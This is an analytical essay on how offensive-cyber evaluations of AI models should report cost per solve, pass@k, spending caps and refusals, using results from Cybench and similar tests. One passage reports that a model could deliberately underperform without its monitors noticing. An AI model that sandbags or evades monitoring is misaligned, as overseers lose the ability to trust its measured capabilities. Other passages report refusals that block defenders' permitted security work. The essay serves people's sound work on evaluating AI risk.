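Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* makes the case for reporting this number alongside the success rate, under the name "Expected Cost per Success". It gives two results for a leading model that it doesn't name:

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per run | Average cost of a successful run | Cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit a misused encryption scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
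| Move through a network and exploit a publicly known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Many criminals could afford $224 or even $965, so Irregular argues that testers should treat challenges like these as practically solved. Success rate alone would make the model seem barely able to do either task.

Failed runs account for nearly all of the spending, about $221 of the $224 and $958 of the $965. A successful run stops when the model reaches the goal, while a failed one often continues to the limit of 100 iterations on the first challenge or 1,000 on the second. The cost of a successful run is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker would have to spend.

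Both estimates may rest on very few successes. Irregular doesn't give the number of runs, but one success in 24 runs, or two in 48, would produce the 4.16% success rate. If it was one in 24, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per solve from $190 to $38,000, so the second challenge may be well within a small criminal group's budget or far outside it.

The same measure already existed for language models in general. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, defined it as the expected cost of one attempt divided by the probability that the attempt succeeds. If every attempt has the same probability `p`, and one attempt's result doesn't affect the next, the first success takes `1/p` attempts on average. At `C` dollars per attempt, the expected cost is:

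`cost per solve = C / p`

For DeepSeek V4 Pro on Rahjerdi's book-review app, the cost per solve is $0.19 / 0.3, or about 63 cents. Rahjerdi reports 62 cents; the difference is due to rounding.

### What has to be true for cost to matter most

Irregular's argument depends on three premises about the attacker.

A model that rarely succeeds is useful to an attacker only if retries are cheap. If a run costs $1 and succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker can expect to spend $100 per success, which is affordable. A price cut can therefore raise the risk even if the model gets no better. Irregular gives the example of an attack whose cost falls from $100,000 to $1,000, so that many more people can afford it.

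Cost per solve is a useful measure only when one success is enough and the attacker can recognize it. In a capture-the-flag test, checking the flag confirms a success. Some real attacks are also easy to check. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan had agents write attacks on QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. When the goal was to gain control of a command line, his software checked whether the attack opened a connection that QuickJS can't normally make. Without a check like this, someone with ten different answers has to choose among them. They could take the most common answer, but Erol and colleagues found that on math and knowledge questions the gain rarely justified the cost of the extra attempts.

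Cost per solve assumes that a failed attempt does the attacker no harm beyond the price of the run. Irregular argues that this is often true, because attacks are hard to trace to a person, a failed attempt may leave the target unchanged, and defenders have to pick out real attacks from a lot of harmless traffic. It is most clearly true when the attacker can practice on a private copy. Heelan's agents could fail as often as his budget allowed, because they worked on his own copy of QuickJS. He points out that in a company's network, by contrast, one wrong action can get the attacker detected and thrown out.

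Irregular accepts that cost per solve is less useful when an attacker gets few tries. A government group trying to break into one particular system, for example, may get only a few before the defenders notice and fix the flaw. If it gets one try at something like the book-review app, GPT-5.5's 70% success rate is much better than V4 Pro's 30%, and V4 Pro's low price hardly matters.

Noise can also raise the cost of attacks useful to such a group. *StealthBench* (2026) counted only solves that a panel of judging models also rated as discreet, and found that each cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as an ordinary solve, depending on the model.

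### The chance of at least one success

If one run fails with probability `1 − p`, then `n` independent runs all fail with probability `(1 − p)^n`. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

`chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n`

V4 Pro solved the app in three of ten runs. Its true success rate could be well below 30%, since the 95% confidence interval goes down to about 11%. The table gives the chance of at least one success at 30% and at 11%.

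| Model and number of runs | Expected cost | If `p` is the observed rate | If V4 Pro's `p` is 11% |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro, 1 run | $0.19 | 30% | 11% |
| V4 Pro, 5 runs | $0.95 | 83% | 44% |
| V4 Pro, 10 runs | $1.90 | 97% | 69% |
| V4 Pro, 34 runs | $6.46 | Over 99% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5, 1 run | $6.62 | 70% | |

Even at a pessimistic 11% success rate, ten V4 Pro runs are about as likely to produce a solve as one GPT-5.5 run, and they cost less than a third as much. For the price of one GPT-5.5 run, an attacker could make 34 attempts with V4 Pro and almost certainly succeed. GPT-5.5's 70% success rate also comes from only ten runs, so it is just as uncertain, but V4 Pro has a large cost advantage. Notebookcheck calculated that V4 Pro was roughly 15 times cheaper per success. At the 11% rate, it would still be more than five times cheaper.

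Cost per solve is an average, so an attacker with a budget of exactly that much has only about a 63% chance of success when `p` is small. A 95% chance takes about three times as much money, or roughly $670 and $2,850 on Irregular's two challenges if the measured success rates are right. An attacker with many targets can rely on the average, because cheap successes will make up for expensive ones. The budget for a 95% chance is more relevant to an attacker who needs to break into one particular system.

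These calculations assume that runs are independent, which is usually reasonable for repeated runs against one unchanged target because every run starts fresh with the same model and prompt. A model that makes the same mistake every time, as MiniMax M2.7 did on the app, can still have independent runs with a very low `p`. But a shared cause can link the results. A provider might serve a weaker version of a model for a whole afternoon, or slow down an account after a few suspicious requests. In the extreme case, V4 Pro's runs all succeed or fail together, and the chance of success stays at 30% however many runs the attacker buys.

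Assuming that runs are independent is a bigger problem when an attacker moves to a new target. An average success rate of 30% could mean a 30% chance on every target, or certain success on three targets in ten and no chance on the rest. Ten runs per target would break into about 97% of the targets in the first case and 30% in the second. Rahjerdi tested only one app, so his results can't show which case is closer to the truth for V4 Pro.

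Older results on programming problems fall between these extremes. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, 2021) tested Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, on 164 problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one attempt at each and 70.2% with 100. If every problem had a 28.8% chance of being solved per attempt, 100 attempts would have solved practically all of them. The 30% it never solved must have been much harder for Codex than the average suggests.

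### Estimating success over several tries: pass@k

Chen and colleagues used a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of `k` attempts at a problem succeeds. Testers often put the observed success rate into the formula above to estimate it, but the results are too low on average. Chen and colleagues give a better method. If `c` of `n` runs succeeded, the tester imagines picking `k` of those runs at random and works out how often every one picked would be a failure:

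`pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)`

Here `C(a, b)` is the number of ways to choose `b` items from `a`. For five tries by V4 Pro, there are 252 ways to choose five of Rahjerdi's ten runs, and 21 of them contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 92%, compared with 83% from the simple formula. For a set of challenges, the tester calculates this estimate for each challenge and averages the results, which accounts for differences in difficulty.

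This method is unbiased, meaning that its errors would average out to zero over many repetitions of the whole test, but a single estimate can still be far off. V4 Pro failed seven times, so any eight of its runs must include a success. The method therefore gives 100% for any `k` of eight or more, even though eight new runs could all fail. To limit this problem, testers need many more runs than the `k` they want to report. Chen and colleagues used 200 attempts per problem to estimate results for `k` up to 100.

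The best settings for one attempt may also differ from the best settings for many. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models did best at a temperature of 0.2 when given a single attempt, and at 0.8 when given 100. A higher temperature makes replies more random, so each attempt is less reliable, but the attempts vary more and at least one is more likely to work. A tester who tunes a model for its single-run success rate may therefore underestimate what an attacker could do with repeated runs.

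Pass@k doesn't account for price, so comparing two models at the same `k` gives the more expensive one a bigger budget. One GPT-5.5 run on the app costs about as much as 34 V4 Pro runs, so an equal-cost comparison would use GPT-5.5's pass@1 and V4 Pro's pass@34. Estimating pass@34 would take more than the ten runs Rahjerdi made.

### The cheapest place to stop

Cost per solve also depends on the cap. If the cap is too low, hardly any run has time to succeed. If it is too high, the tester pays for long runs that were never going to work. To find the best cap, suppose the tester restarts the model from scratch each time a run reaches a cap of `c`. Each run then costs either its full price or `c`, whichever is lower, so:

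`cost per solve at cap c = average of min(full cost of run, c) / share of runs solved by c`

For example, suppose ten runs each have a $10 cap. Four find the flag, at costs of $1.00, $1.20, $1.50 and $8.00, and the other six reach the cap without finding it.

| Cap | Solved | Total cost of ten runs | Cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 1 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| $1.20 | 2 | $11.80 | $5.90 |
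| $1.50 | 3 | $14.20 | $4.73 |
| $3.00 | 3 | $24.70 | $8.23 |
| $8.00 | 4 | $59.70 | $14.93 |
| $10.00 | 4 | $71.70 | $17.93 |

Cost per solve is lowest with a cap of $1.50 per run, although only three of the four solves occur within that cap. Most of the money spent beyond it goes to runs that never succeed. An attacker who stops each unsuccessful run at $1.50 and starts a new one will spend about a quarter as much per success as one who lets every run continue to $10.

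Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman (1993), in *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms*, studied the same problem for programs that always give a correct answer but take a random amount of time. They proved that if someone knows how the running times vary, the best strategy is to restart the program at a fixed cutoff, chosen using the same ratio as above. For when this isn't known, they proposed a sequence of cutoffs that begins 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4. It mixes many short runs with a few long ones, and its expected running time exceeds the best possible by at most a logarithmic factor. An attacker who doesn't know the best spending cap could use the same sequence with cutoffs in dollars.

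As expected, AISI and Irregular found that cost per success on some of their difficult challenges fell and then rose as the budget increased. It fell at first because more runs succeeded, then rose because runs continued after the model had made a fatal mistake or reached a dead end. AISI recommends calculating cost per success at several budgets, because using only a high budget may make an attack look more expensive than it needs to be.

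Irregular's network challenge may be an example of this. The average run cost $40.18, but the average successful run cost $7.15. If every successful run cost less than $10, a $10 cap would have kept them all and cut the cost per solve from $965 to $240 or less. A lower cap could save much less on the encryption challenge, where successful runs cost nearly as much as the average run.

DeepSeek V4 Flash's Cybench runs also cost more per solve when the cap is raised past its best value. Kassianik and colleagues report that the runs cost $30.43 in total with a cap of $0.80 and $48.88 with a cap of $2.10. The lower cap gave 89 successful runs, at about 34 cents each. The higher cap added 12 more for an extra $18.45, or about $1.54 each. The higher cap may still be worth it for someone who needs those particular challenges solved, but the lower cap is better for someone who wants the most solves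 for their money.

A tester who picks the best cap from a few runs tends to underestimate the true cost per solve. In the ten-run example, the $1.50 cap gives the lowest cost per solve because one run happened to succeed at exactly that point. In another ten runs, that success might come at $1.60, and the $1.50 cap would miss it. The tester should choose the cap with one set of runs and measure the cost per solve with another.

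The best cap also varies between challenges. *Restart Schedules for Ensembles of Problem Instances* (Streeter, Golovin and Smith, 2007) examines how to choose one restart schedule for a set of problems when each may have a different ideal schedule. A single cap for a set of hacking challenges will waste money on some and stop too early on others. The cap with the lowest overall cost per solve will probably leave the hardest challenges unsolved, and those are often the ones that matter most in a risk assessment.

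### What zero solves can rule out

When a model fails every attempt, the formula divides by zero. Erol and colleagues treat the cost as infinite, which is right if success is impossible. But ten failures don't show that it is, since a model with a 10% success rate would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time.

A tester can still calculate a minimum. If the true success rate is `p`, the chance of `n` failures in a row is `(1 − p)^n`. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

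`highest plausible p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large`

Dividing the cost of a run by `3/n` gives a third of the total spent. So after a long series of failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the cost per solve is more than about a third of the money spent. For small numbers of runs the exact formula gives a somewhat higher minimum. It gives these results for some of the models that never solved Rahjerdi's app:

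| Model | Runs | Total spent | Cost per solve is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10 | $0.80 | $0.31 |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 10 | $5.30 | $2.05 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 10 | $7.20 | $2.78 |
| MiniMax M3 | 3 | $20.25 | $10.69 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 6 | $52.26 | $22.16 |

Rahjerdi's test can't rule out that V4 Flash is cheaper per solve than V4 Pro, which cost 62 cents. V4 Flash could succeed in only one run in five and still cost 40 cents per solve. Qwen 3.7 Max is almost certainly more expensive per solve on this app than GPT-5.5, which cost $9.46. These minimums apply only to the caps and harness that Rahjerdi used.

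Irregular recommends reporting how much a tester spent before giving up. It contrasts a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 with one abandoned after $2. If each amount were spread over many runs, failure after $10,000 would show that a solve costs more than about $3,300, and failure after $2 would show that it costs more than about 67 cents.

Test data rarely support a sharp distinction between attacks a model can't carry out and attacks that are only expensive. Irregular also writes that zero successes are a likely sign of a real limit on what the model can do, while any success rate above zero is a question of cost. But in its own example of a $1 run with a 1% success rate, 100 runs would produce no successes 37% of the time, and the tester would then report a capability limit for an attack that costs $100 on average. To show that a solve costs more than $100, the tester would have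 to spend about $300 without a success, and to show that it costs more than $10,000, about $30,000.

### One name for several calculations

Published figures for cost per solve can differ because testers calculate them differently. Kassianik and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 cost $1.16 per solve on Cybench. They divided the total cost of its runs, $42.47, by 36.7, the average number of challenges it solved in one round. But the model went through the challenges three times, and the $42.47 must cover all three rounds. Claude Opus 4.8's runs, for example, cost $94.58 in total, more than the $81.90 maximum for a single round of 39 challenges capped at $2.10 each.

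GPT-5.5 succeeded in 110 runs over the three rounds, so it cost about 39 cents per successful run. The same correction applies to the other models:

| Model and cap | Successful runs | Published cost per solve | Cost per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, $0.80 | 89 | $1.03 | $0.34 |
| GPT-5.5, $2.10 | 110 | $1.16 | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, $2.10 | 101 | $1.45 | $0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, $2.10 (July run) | 89 | $3.18 | $1.06 |
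| DeepSeek V4 Pro, $0.75 | 50 | $3.78 | $1.29 |

The correction lowers all the figures by about two thirds, so their order stays the same, but it matters for comparisons with other tests. GPT-5.5's $9.46 on the book-review app is about eight times the published Cybench figure but 24 times the corrected one.

The average cost per solve for a set of challenges also hides how much the cost varies between them. Suppose a model makes 100 runs on each of two challenges, at $1 per run. It solves one every time and the other only once. Overall it costs $200 for 101 solves, or $1.98 per solve, but the second challenge costs $100 per solve. A tester could lower the overall figure by adding easy challenges. Erol and colleagues avoid this by calculating the cost for each problem separately and then averaging. They assume that a user would hire a human expert whenever that is cheaper than the model, so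 unsolved problems don't make the average infinite.

Rahjerdi's test allows a rough comparison between human and model costs. He valued his time at about $250 an hour, so the 15 minutes he needed to find the flaw would cost around $63. GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro cost far less, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost only slightly less, at $45.75.

Other testers report the inverse, successes per dollar. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) reports the number of successful attacks per $1,000 on ExploitGym, a set of 869 cases. The paper's own agent system achieved 8.64 with GLM-5.3, compared with 4.19 for GPT-5.5, or about $116 and $239 per success. A small advantage of this measure is that a model with no successes gets a zero instead of an undefined cost.

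The cost of the successful run is usually the lowest and most misleading figure a tester could publish. On Heelan's hardest task, GPT-5.2 found a working attack in a run that cost about $50. But Heelan was running four agents in parallel, and he estimates that the true cost was closer to $150.

Even a correct cost per solve can be misleading if a model refuses most of its runs. The cheapest solves in the study by Kassianik and colleagues came from GPT-5.6 Sol before account verification, at 42 cents by their method or 14 cents per successful run. Sol refused nearly all of those runs, and the refusals cost almost nothing.

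## How should refusals be counted?

Kassianik and colleagues counted GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals as failures, which is why its first Cybench score was only 9.4%. That score is right for a security firm using an ordinary account at the time, which would probably have got a similar result. But it is a poor measure of Sol's skill, because Sol succeeded in every run it didn't refuse.

### What the model sells and what it can do

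The firm wants to know what it can get from the model as sold. A refusal leaves the work undone, so it counts as a failure like any other. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that network defenders have been facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

A developer or government institute assessing risk wants to know what the model could do if it tried. For that purpose, a refusal is missing data, because the run ended before showing whether the model would have succeeded. The developer can also change its safeguards at any time, and the model would still have the skill.

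Counting refusals as failures can give a very different score from leaving them out. *EnigmaForge* (2026) consists of puzzles hidden in stories and has nothing to do with hacking, but the provider's filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on each of the 14 that got through. If refusals counted as failures, its overall score would be about 2%. A leaderboard that counts them this way partly ranks models by how often their providers' filters let the questions through.

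### How refusals happen

Some refusals come from a filter, which is separate software that screens the model's inputs and outputs. Claude Fable 5's Cybench refusals came from a filter and cost about 1.4 cents each.

The model itself can also refuse, because its developer trained it to. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI measured how often its models complete requests for advanced attack work, such as combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with the filter on and 2.0% with it off. The filter made little difference because the model itself refused nearly all of them.

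Other refusals come midway through a run, as Claude Opus 4.8's did on the book-review app, when the model may already have done most of the work. In *MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), agents attacked 13 Android apps. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 refused in a total of 66 runs, but 11 of those runs still produced a working attack because the agent had either saved its attack before refusing or carried on afterwards.

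A model may also do a safer task than the one it was given. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) includes a request to try an exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5 replied, "I can help with the defensive version," and suggested ways to check whether the user's own systems were exposed.

The hardest case to detect is when the model works on the challenge but does worse than it could, because the log looks like an ordinary failure. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was able to underperform on purpose without OpenAI's monitors noticing. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade the monitors in those tests, so the results are evidence that Astra can hide a lack of effort when told to, but they don't show how often it would do so in a normal test.

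### Detecting them

Kassianik and colleagues searched for phrases that expressed inability, as well as apologies and references to policy. In the Cybench totals, the researchers counted a run as refused only if it also failed.

Searching for the phrases about inability could count ordinary failures as refusals. For example, an agent that has run out of ideas may write that it was unable to find the flag, and the search would match that. GPT-5.5 failed seven runs, and the researchers classed all seven as refusals. The filter may have stopped all of them, or the model may have given up on some. The published totals don't separate filter codes from matched phrases.

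Stopping a run at the first apparent refusal, as their harness did, can also cut off an attempt that would have succeeded. A model might apologize for a bug in its own code before fixing it, or refuse once and then continue, as some models did in *MobileCybench*. Claude Fable 5 refused in 5 of its 93 runs on the Splunk exercise and still earned most of the points.

The rule can also miss refusals. GPT-5.5 offered a "defensive version" without apologizing or saying it couldn't help. Models also word their refusals differently. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026), GPT-5.1 Codex Max gave the same one-sentence apology every time, while other models that always refused explained why. A list of phrases that catches every refusal from one model may therefore miss many from another.

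Server errors can also be miscounted as refusals. An early draft of *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reported that Claude refused 42% of the time. The researchers later withdrew that figure because they had mistaken errors from Anthropic's overloaded servers for refusals. They now report no refusals that lasted beyond the first few steps in any of the study's 400 runs.

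*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of biology tasks, used a more careful method. Software first separated out filter blocks, provider errors and runs that produced nothing. For requests made directly to the model, a second model then read the whole transcript and decided whether the first had refused. Reading the whole transcript makes it easier to tell a refusal from a failed attempt, but the second model can also make mistakes. A tester could check a sample by hand to estimate how often it does.

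### The lowest and highest possible scores

A tester who can't find out what would have happened in the refused runs can still calculate the two extremes. The floor assumes that all of them would have failed, and the ceiling that all would have succeeded:

`floor = solved runs / all runs`

`ceiling = (solved runs + refused runs) / all runs`

Runs that included a refusal but still solved the task, like the 11 in *MobileCybench*, count only as solved. The table applies these formulas to Kassianik and colleagues' counts from tests run before OpenAI verified their account. Each model had 117 runs.

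| Model | Solved | Refused | Failed otherwise | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 110 | 7 | 0 | 94.0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 101 | 0 | 16 | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93 | 10 | 14 | 79.5% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (July run) | 89 | 5 | 23 | 76.1% | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77 | 39 | 1 | 65.8% | 99.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 | 106 | 0 | 9.4% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 117 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

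Claude Fable 5's range is so wide that the model could rank first or last in the table, and Sol's range is almost as wide. But refusals can't have changed the order of GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Opus 4.8, because the bottom of GPT-5.5's range is above V4 Flash's score, which is above the top of Opus 4.8's range. Luna's range includes V4 Flash's score, so Luna might have scored higher than V4 Flash if it had refused nothing.

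These ranges depend on accurate refusal counts. If GPT-5.5 tried and failed some of the seven tasks counted as refusals, its ceiling is below 100%. If a model held back without refusing, its true ability could be above its ceiling.

The ranges also don't account for luck or changes in test conditions. Luna's score after verification was below its earlier floor. That floor describes only the 117 runs it was calculated from, and another 117 runs can score lower.

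Results for each challenge could narrow a range. Terra's 39 refusals could be one refusal on every challenge, in which case the other two runs on each would give a good idea of its skill. They could also be three refusals on each of 13 challenges, leaving those 13 untested. For Sol, the totals alone show that most challenges went untested. Its 11 accepted runs covered between 4 and 11 challenges, so it refused all three runs on at least 28 of the 39.

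### Why not leave the refused runs out?

A simpler approach is to divide the solved runs by the runs that the model didn't refuse. *BioSecBench-Refusal* calculates its pass rates this way, and also leaves out attempts that failed to run. The method works if refusals are random, because the remaining runs are then a fair sample of the test. If the model refuses mostly on certain tasks, the pass rate reflects a different mix of tasks from the original test.

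Suppose a model would solve 90% of easy challenges and 10% of hard ones, or 50 out of 100 runs split evenly between them. If it refuses 40 of the hard runs and none of the easy ones, it solves 45 easy runs and one of the ten remaining hard runs. Excluding refusals, its score is 46 out of 60, or 77%, although its real success rate is 50%. Counting refusals as failures gives a floor of 46%, and counting them as successes gives a ceiling of 86%. This range is less precise than a single score, but it contains the real rate.

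Refusals often cluster around particular kinds of task or wording. In *MobileCybench*, when the agents didn't have the source code, Opus 4.8 refused 34.6% of runs in which it had to write a malicious app for the victim's phone, but only 4.3% of runs in which it attacked an app's server remotely. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a network defense contest. Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words associated with attacks, compared with 11.2% of similar requests without them.

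Leaving out refusals can make a model look better or worse than it is, because the accepted tasks aren't necessarily the easy ones. Several of the 14 puzzles that reached Claude Fable 5.1 were among the hardest in *EnigmaForge*. Readers can't tell from the score alone whether it is too high or too low.

The GPT-5.6 models provide a rough check, because Kassianik and colleagues tested them before and after account verification:

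| Model | Cybench before, without refused runs | Cybench after, all runs | Splunk before | Splunk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98.7% | 85.5% | 92.1% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 86.9% | 72.6% | 83.7% | 71.2% |

Leaving out the refused runs seems to have overstated each model's Cybench score by 13 or 14 points. But all three models also scored 12 to 15 points lower on the Splunk exercise in late July, and none of them had refused anything there in the first test. Something other than refusals, such as a change in OpenAI's systems, probably lowered the late July results. If it lowered the Cybench scores by a similar amount, the rates without refused runs were close to what Sol and Terra could do at the time of the first test.

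That would be partly luck in Sol's case. Sol accepted only 11 runs and succeeded in all of them, so its true success rate on the kind of challenge it accepted could plausibly be as low as 76%. The later Cybench scores may also include some refusals, since the researchers don't report refusal counts for them.

### Early refusals make solves look cheap

Suppose a model refuses a share `r` of its runs at no cost. Each accepted run costs `c` on average and succeeds with probability `q`. The cost per solve is then:

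`cost per solve = (1 − r) × c / ((1 − r) × q) = c / q`

Refusals cancel out of the cost per solve, so a model that refuses 90% of its runs can have the same cost per solve as one that never refuses. That is reasonable for a customer who has thousands of similar targets and doesn't mind which ones the model accepts, but badly misleading for a customer with one target that the model always refuses, who won't get a solve however much they spend.

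If the accepted challenges are easier than average, refusals also lower the average cost per solve. Sol averaged 1.4 tool calls per run in its first test. If the refused runs made no calls, its 11 successful runs averaged about 15, while GPT-5.5 averaged about 21 over all its runs. Sol may need fewer commands for the same challenge, but easier challenges probably explain some of its low cost per solve.

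Late refusals have the opposite effect, because the customer pays for all the work done before the refusal. Testers can show both effects by reporting the average cost of accepted and refused runs separately.

### Access with the safeguards off

The most direct way to measure skill is to test the model without its safeguards. Developers allow some institutes and researchers to do this, including AISI in its Zero Energy tests. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) also used this access for its main experiments, which gave models two hours to turn known bugs into working attacks.

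Scores from such tests aren't comparable with what an ordinary customer would get, and researchers without the same access can't rerun them. The scores may not be comparable with each other either. Wang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 in collaboration with Anthropic, and it solved 15 tasks. The newer Opus 4.7, which they don't list as part of that collaboration, solved 7.

The lengths of the runs suggest that something stopped Opus 4.7 early. Its runs averaged 14 minutes overall and 22 minutes when they succeeded, so its failed runs were shorter than its successful ones. Failed runs usually last longer, as they did for Opus 4.6, whose runs averaged 67 minutes overall and 18 minutes when they succeeded. Refusals by the model itself would explain the difference, since it can still refuse when the filter is off. Opus 4.7 may also have given up sooner.

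### Vetted accounts

Developers also reduce refusals for customers they have vetted. OpenAI's program, Daybreak, has two levels of access. The lower level, Daybreak Blue, gives approved customers general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards. Vals lists Daybreak Blue in its results as if it were a model. The higher level, Daybreak Red, also offers models trained specifically for security work.

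Sol's jump after verification suggests that approval can change a score greatly, so it is unfair to compare one company's models on a vetted account with another's on an ordinary account. The later results from Kassianik and colleagues have this problem, because they tested the GPT-5.6 models from a verified account but mention no equivalent approval from Anthropic for Claude Fable 5.

Approval from both companies doesn't make the conditions equal either. In *MobileCybench*, Opus 4.8 refused 25.0% of its runs and Opus 5 refused 42.4%, even though Anthropic had approved the researchers for security work. The researchers saw no refusals in the available transcripts of the other three agents. In the malicious-app setting without source code, GPT-5.6 Sol successfully attacked seven of the 13 apps and Opus 5 attacked six. Opus 5 refused 46.2% of its runs in that setting, so Sol's one-app lead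 is no evidence that it is more skilled.

Even two models from the same company can differ in how often they refuse a customer with the same access. In late November 2026, OpenAI listed GPT-6 Sol as having reduced refusals under Daybreak Blue. The newer GPT-6.2 Sol kept its standard safeguards unless the customer had Daybreak Red, which individuals couldn't apply for. An independent researcher with Blue access would therefore get fewer refusals from the older model, and could wrongly conclude that OpenAI's models had got worse at hacking.

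Even after approval, OpenAI leaves reduced refusals off until someone switches them on, and they don't work through every interface for every model. OpenAI has also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more when a user is flagged as potentially high risk. A tester who sends hundreds of hacking challenges might be flagged, and the model could then refuse more in later runs than in earlier ones.

### Models that refuse less

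OpenAI also sells versions of its models that it has trained to refuse less. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is based on GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 95.0% of the advanced requests, compared with about 2% for Sol. The previous Cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%.

GPT-5.6-Cyber's scores are not a reliable estimate of how Sol would score without refusals, because OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to do better at certain security tasks. It beat Sol on ExploitGym, but Sol did better on ExploitBench with the usual limit of 300 turns. Sol also did better on a test of finding and reporting flaws, where OpenAI thinks GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter reports lowered its score. GPT-5.6-Cyber's results could therefore be higher or lower than Sol's would be if Sol accepted every task.

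Testing open-weight models avoids much of the problem. Testers can run them on their own machines without a provider's filter, and other researchers can repeat the test without approval. Neither DeepSeek model refused any Cybench run in the study by Kassianik and colleagues. Open models can still refuse, though, and the one in *Defensive Refusal Bias* refused 6.6% of the time. A comparison limited to open-weight models would also leave out the strongest closed models, which are often the ones risk assessors most want to understand.

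### Reporting both figures

Any tester can publish the floor, the ceiling and the number of refusals without special access. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* similarly lists each model's refusal rate next to its success at the task. The buyer can use the floor, and the risk assessor can see how much is unknown.

These figures can be compared only between tests that detect refusals the same way and use the same kind of account. Testers should publish the detection rule, access level, interface and date with them. For Terra's first Cybench test, the entry could read: 77 solved, 39 refused and 1 failed otherwise; 65.8% to 99.1%; phrase matching and filter codes; OpenAI's API, account not yet verified; July 10, 2026.

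## How much of a gap between models is chance or harness?

The floor and ceiling account for refusals but not for chance. GPT-5.5 solved Rahjerdi's book-review app in seven of ten runs and DeepSeek V4 Pro in three, and another ten runs of each could easily give a different gap. The harness can also affect the gap, because a model may do better in one harness than in another. Testers can calculate how large a gap chance could produce, but to measure the harness's effect they have to run the same model in more than one.

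### What ten runs can show

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably consistent with a result. The simplest formula adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, but it fails for small tests. If a model solves ten out of ten, the formula gives a range of 100% to 100%, as if an eleventh run couldn't fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead. For a success rate `p` in `n` runs, with `z = 1.96`:

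`Wilson interval = (p + z²/2n ± z × sqrt(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)`

It gives these ranges for Rahjerdi's test:

| Result | Models | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7/10 | GPT-5.5 | 40–89% |
| 3/10 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11–60% |
| 2/10 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 | 6–51% |
| 0/10 | DeepSeek V4 Flash and five others | 0–28% |
| 1/1 | Kimi K2.6 | 21–100% |

Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the models is real, so it is better to test the difference directly, and Fisher's exact test does this for small numbers. GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro had ten successes between them in 20 runs, split seven to three. If the choice of model made no difference, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time (p = 0.18). Researchers usually want less than 5% before they call a difference real. This doesn't show that the two models are equally good, because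 ten runs each would often miss a large difference.

The evidence for GPT-5.5's lead over the models that failed all ten runs is much stronger (p = 0.003). But the nine models in Rahjerdi's main group form 36 pairs, so one or two pairs could pass the 5% test by luck even if all nine models were equally good.

A tester can estimate in advance how many runs a comparison needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates `p1` and `p2` at the 5% level, the approximate number is:

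`runs per model = 7.85 × (p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)) / (p1 − p2)²`

Distinguishing a 70% success rate from a 30% one takes about 21 runs per model, or a few more with Fisher's test, which is stricter. Distinguishing 70% from 60% takes about 350 runs per model. At $6.62 a run, the GPT-5.5 runs alone would cost over $2,300, more than Rahjerdi's whole budget.

### More runs or more challenges?

Even 350 runs on the app would show only how good a model is at that app. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the uncertainty that comes from the choice of challenges from the uncertainty that comes from luck in each run. With `n` challenges and `K` runs on each:

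`variance of the average score = (V + W/K) / n`

`V` measures how much the model's true success rate varies between challenges, and `W` how much results vary between runs on the same challenge. More runs per challenge reduce only the `W` part, while more challenges reduce both. In one of Miller's examples, true success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, which makes `V` 1/12 and `W` 1/6. A tester who can afford 100 runs would then get these margins of error:

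| Challenges | Runs on each | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | ±57 points |
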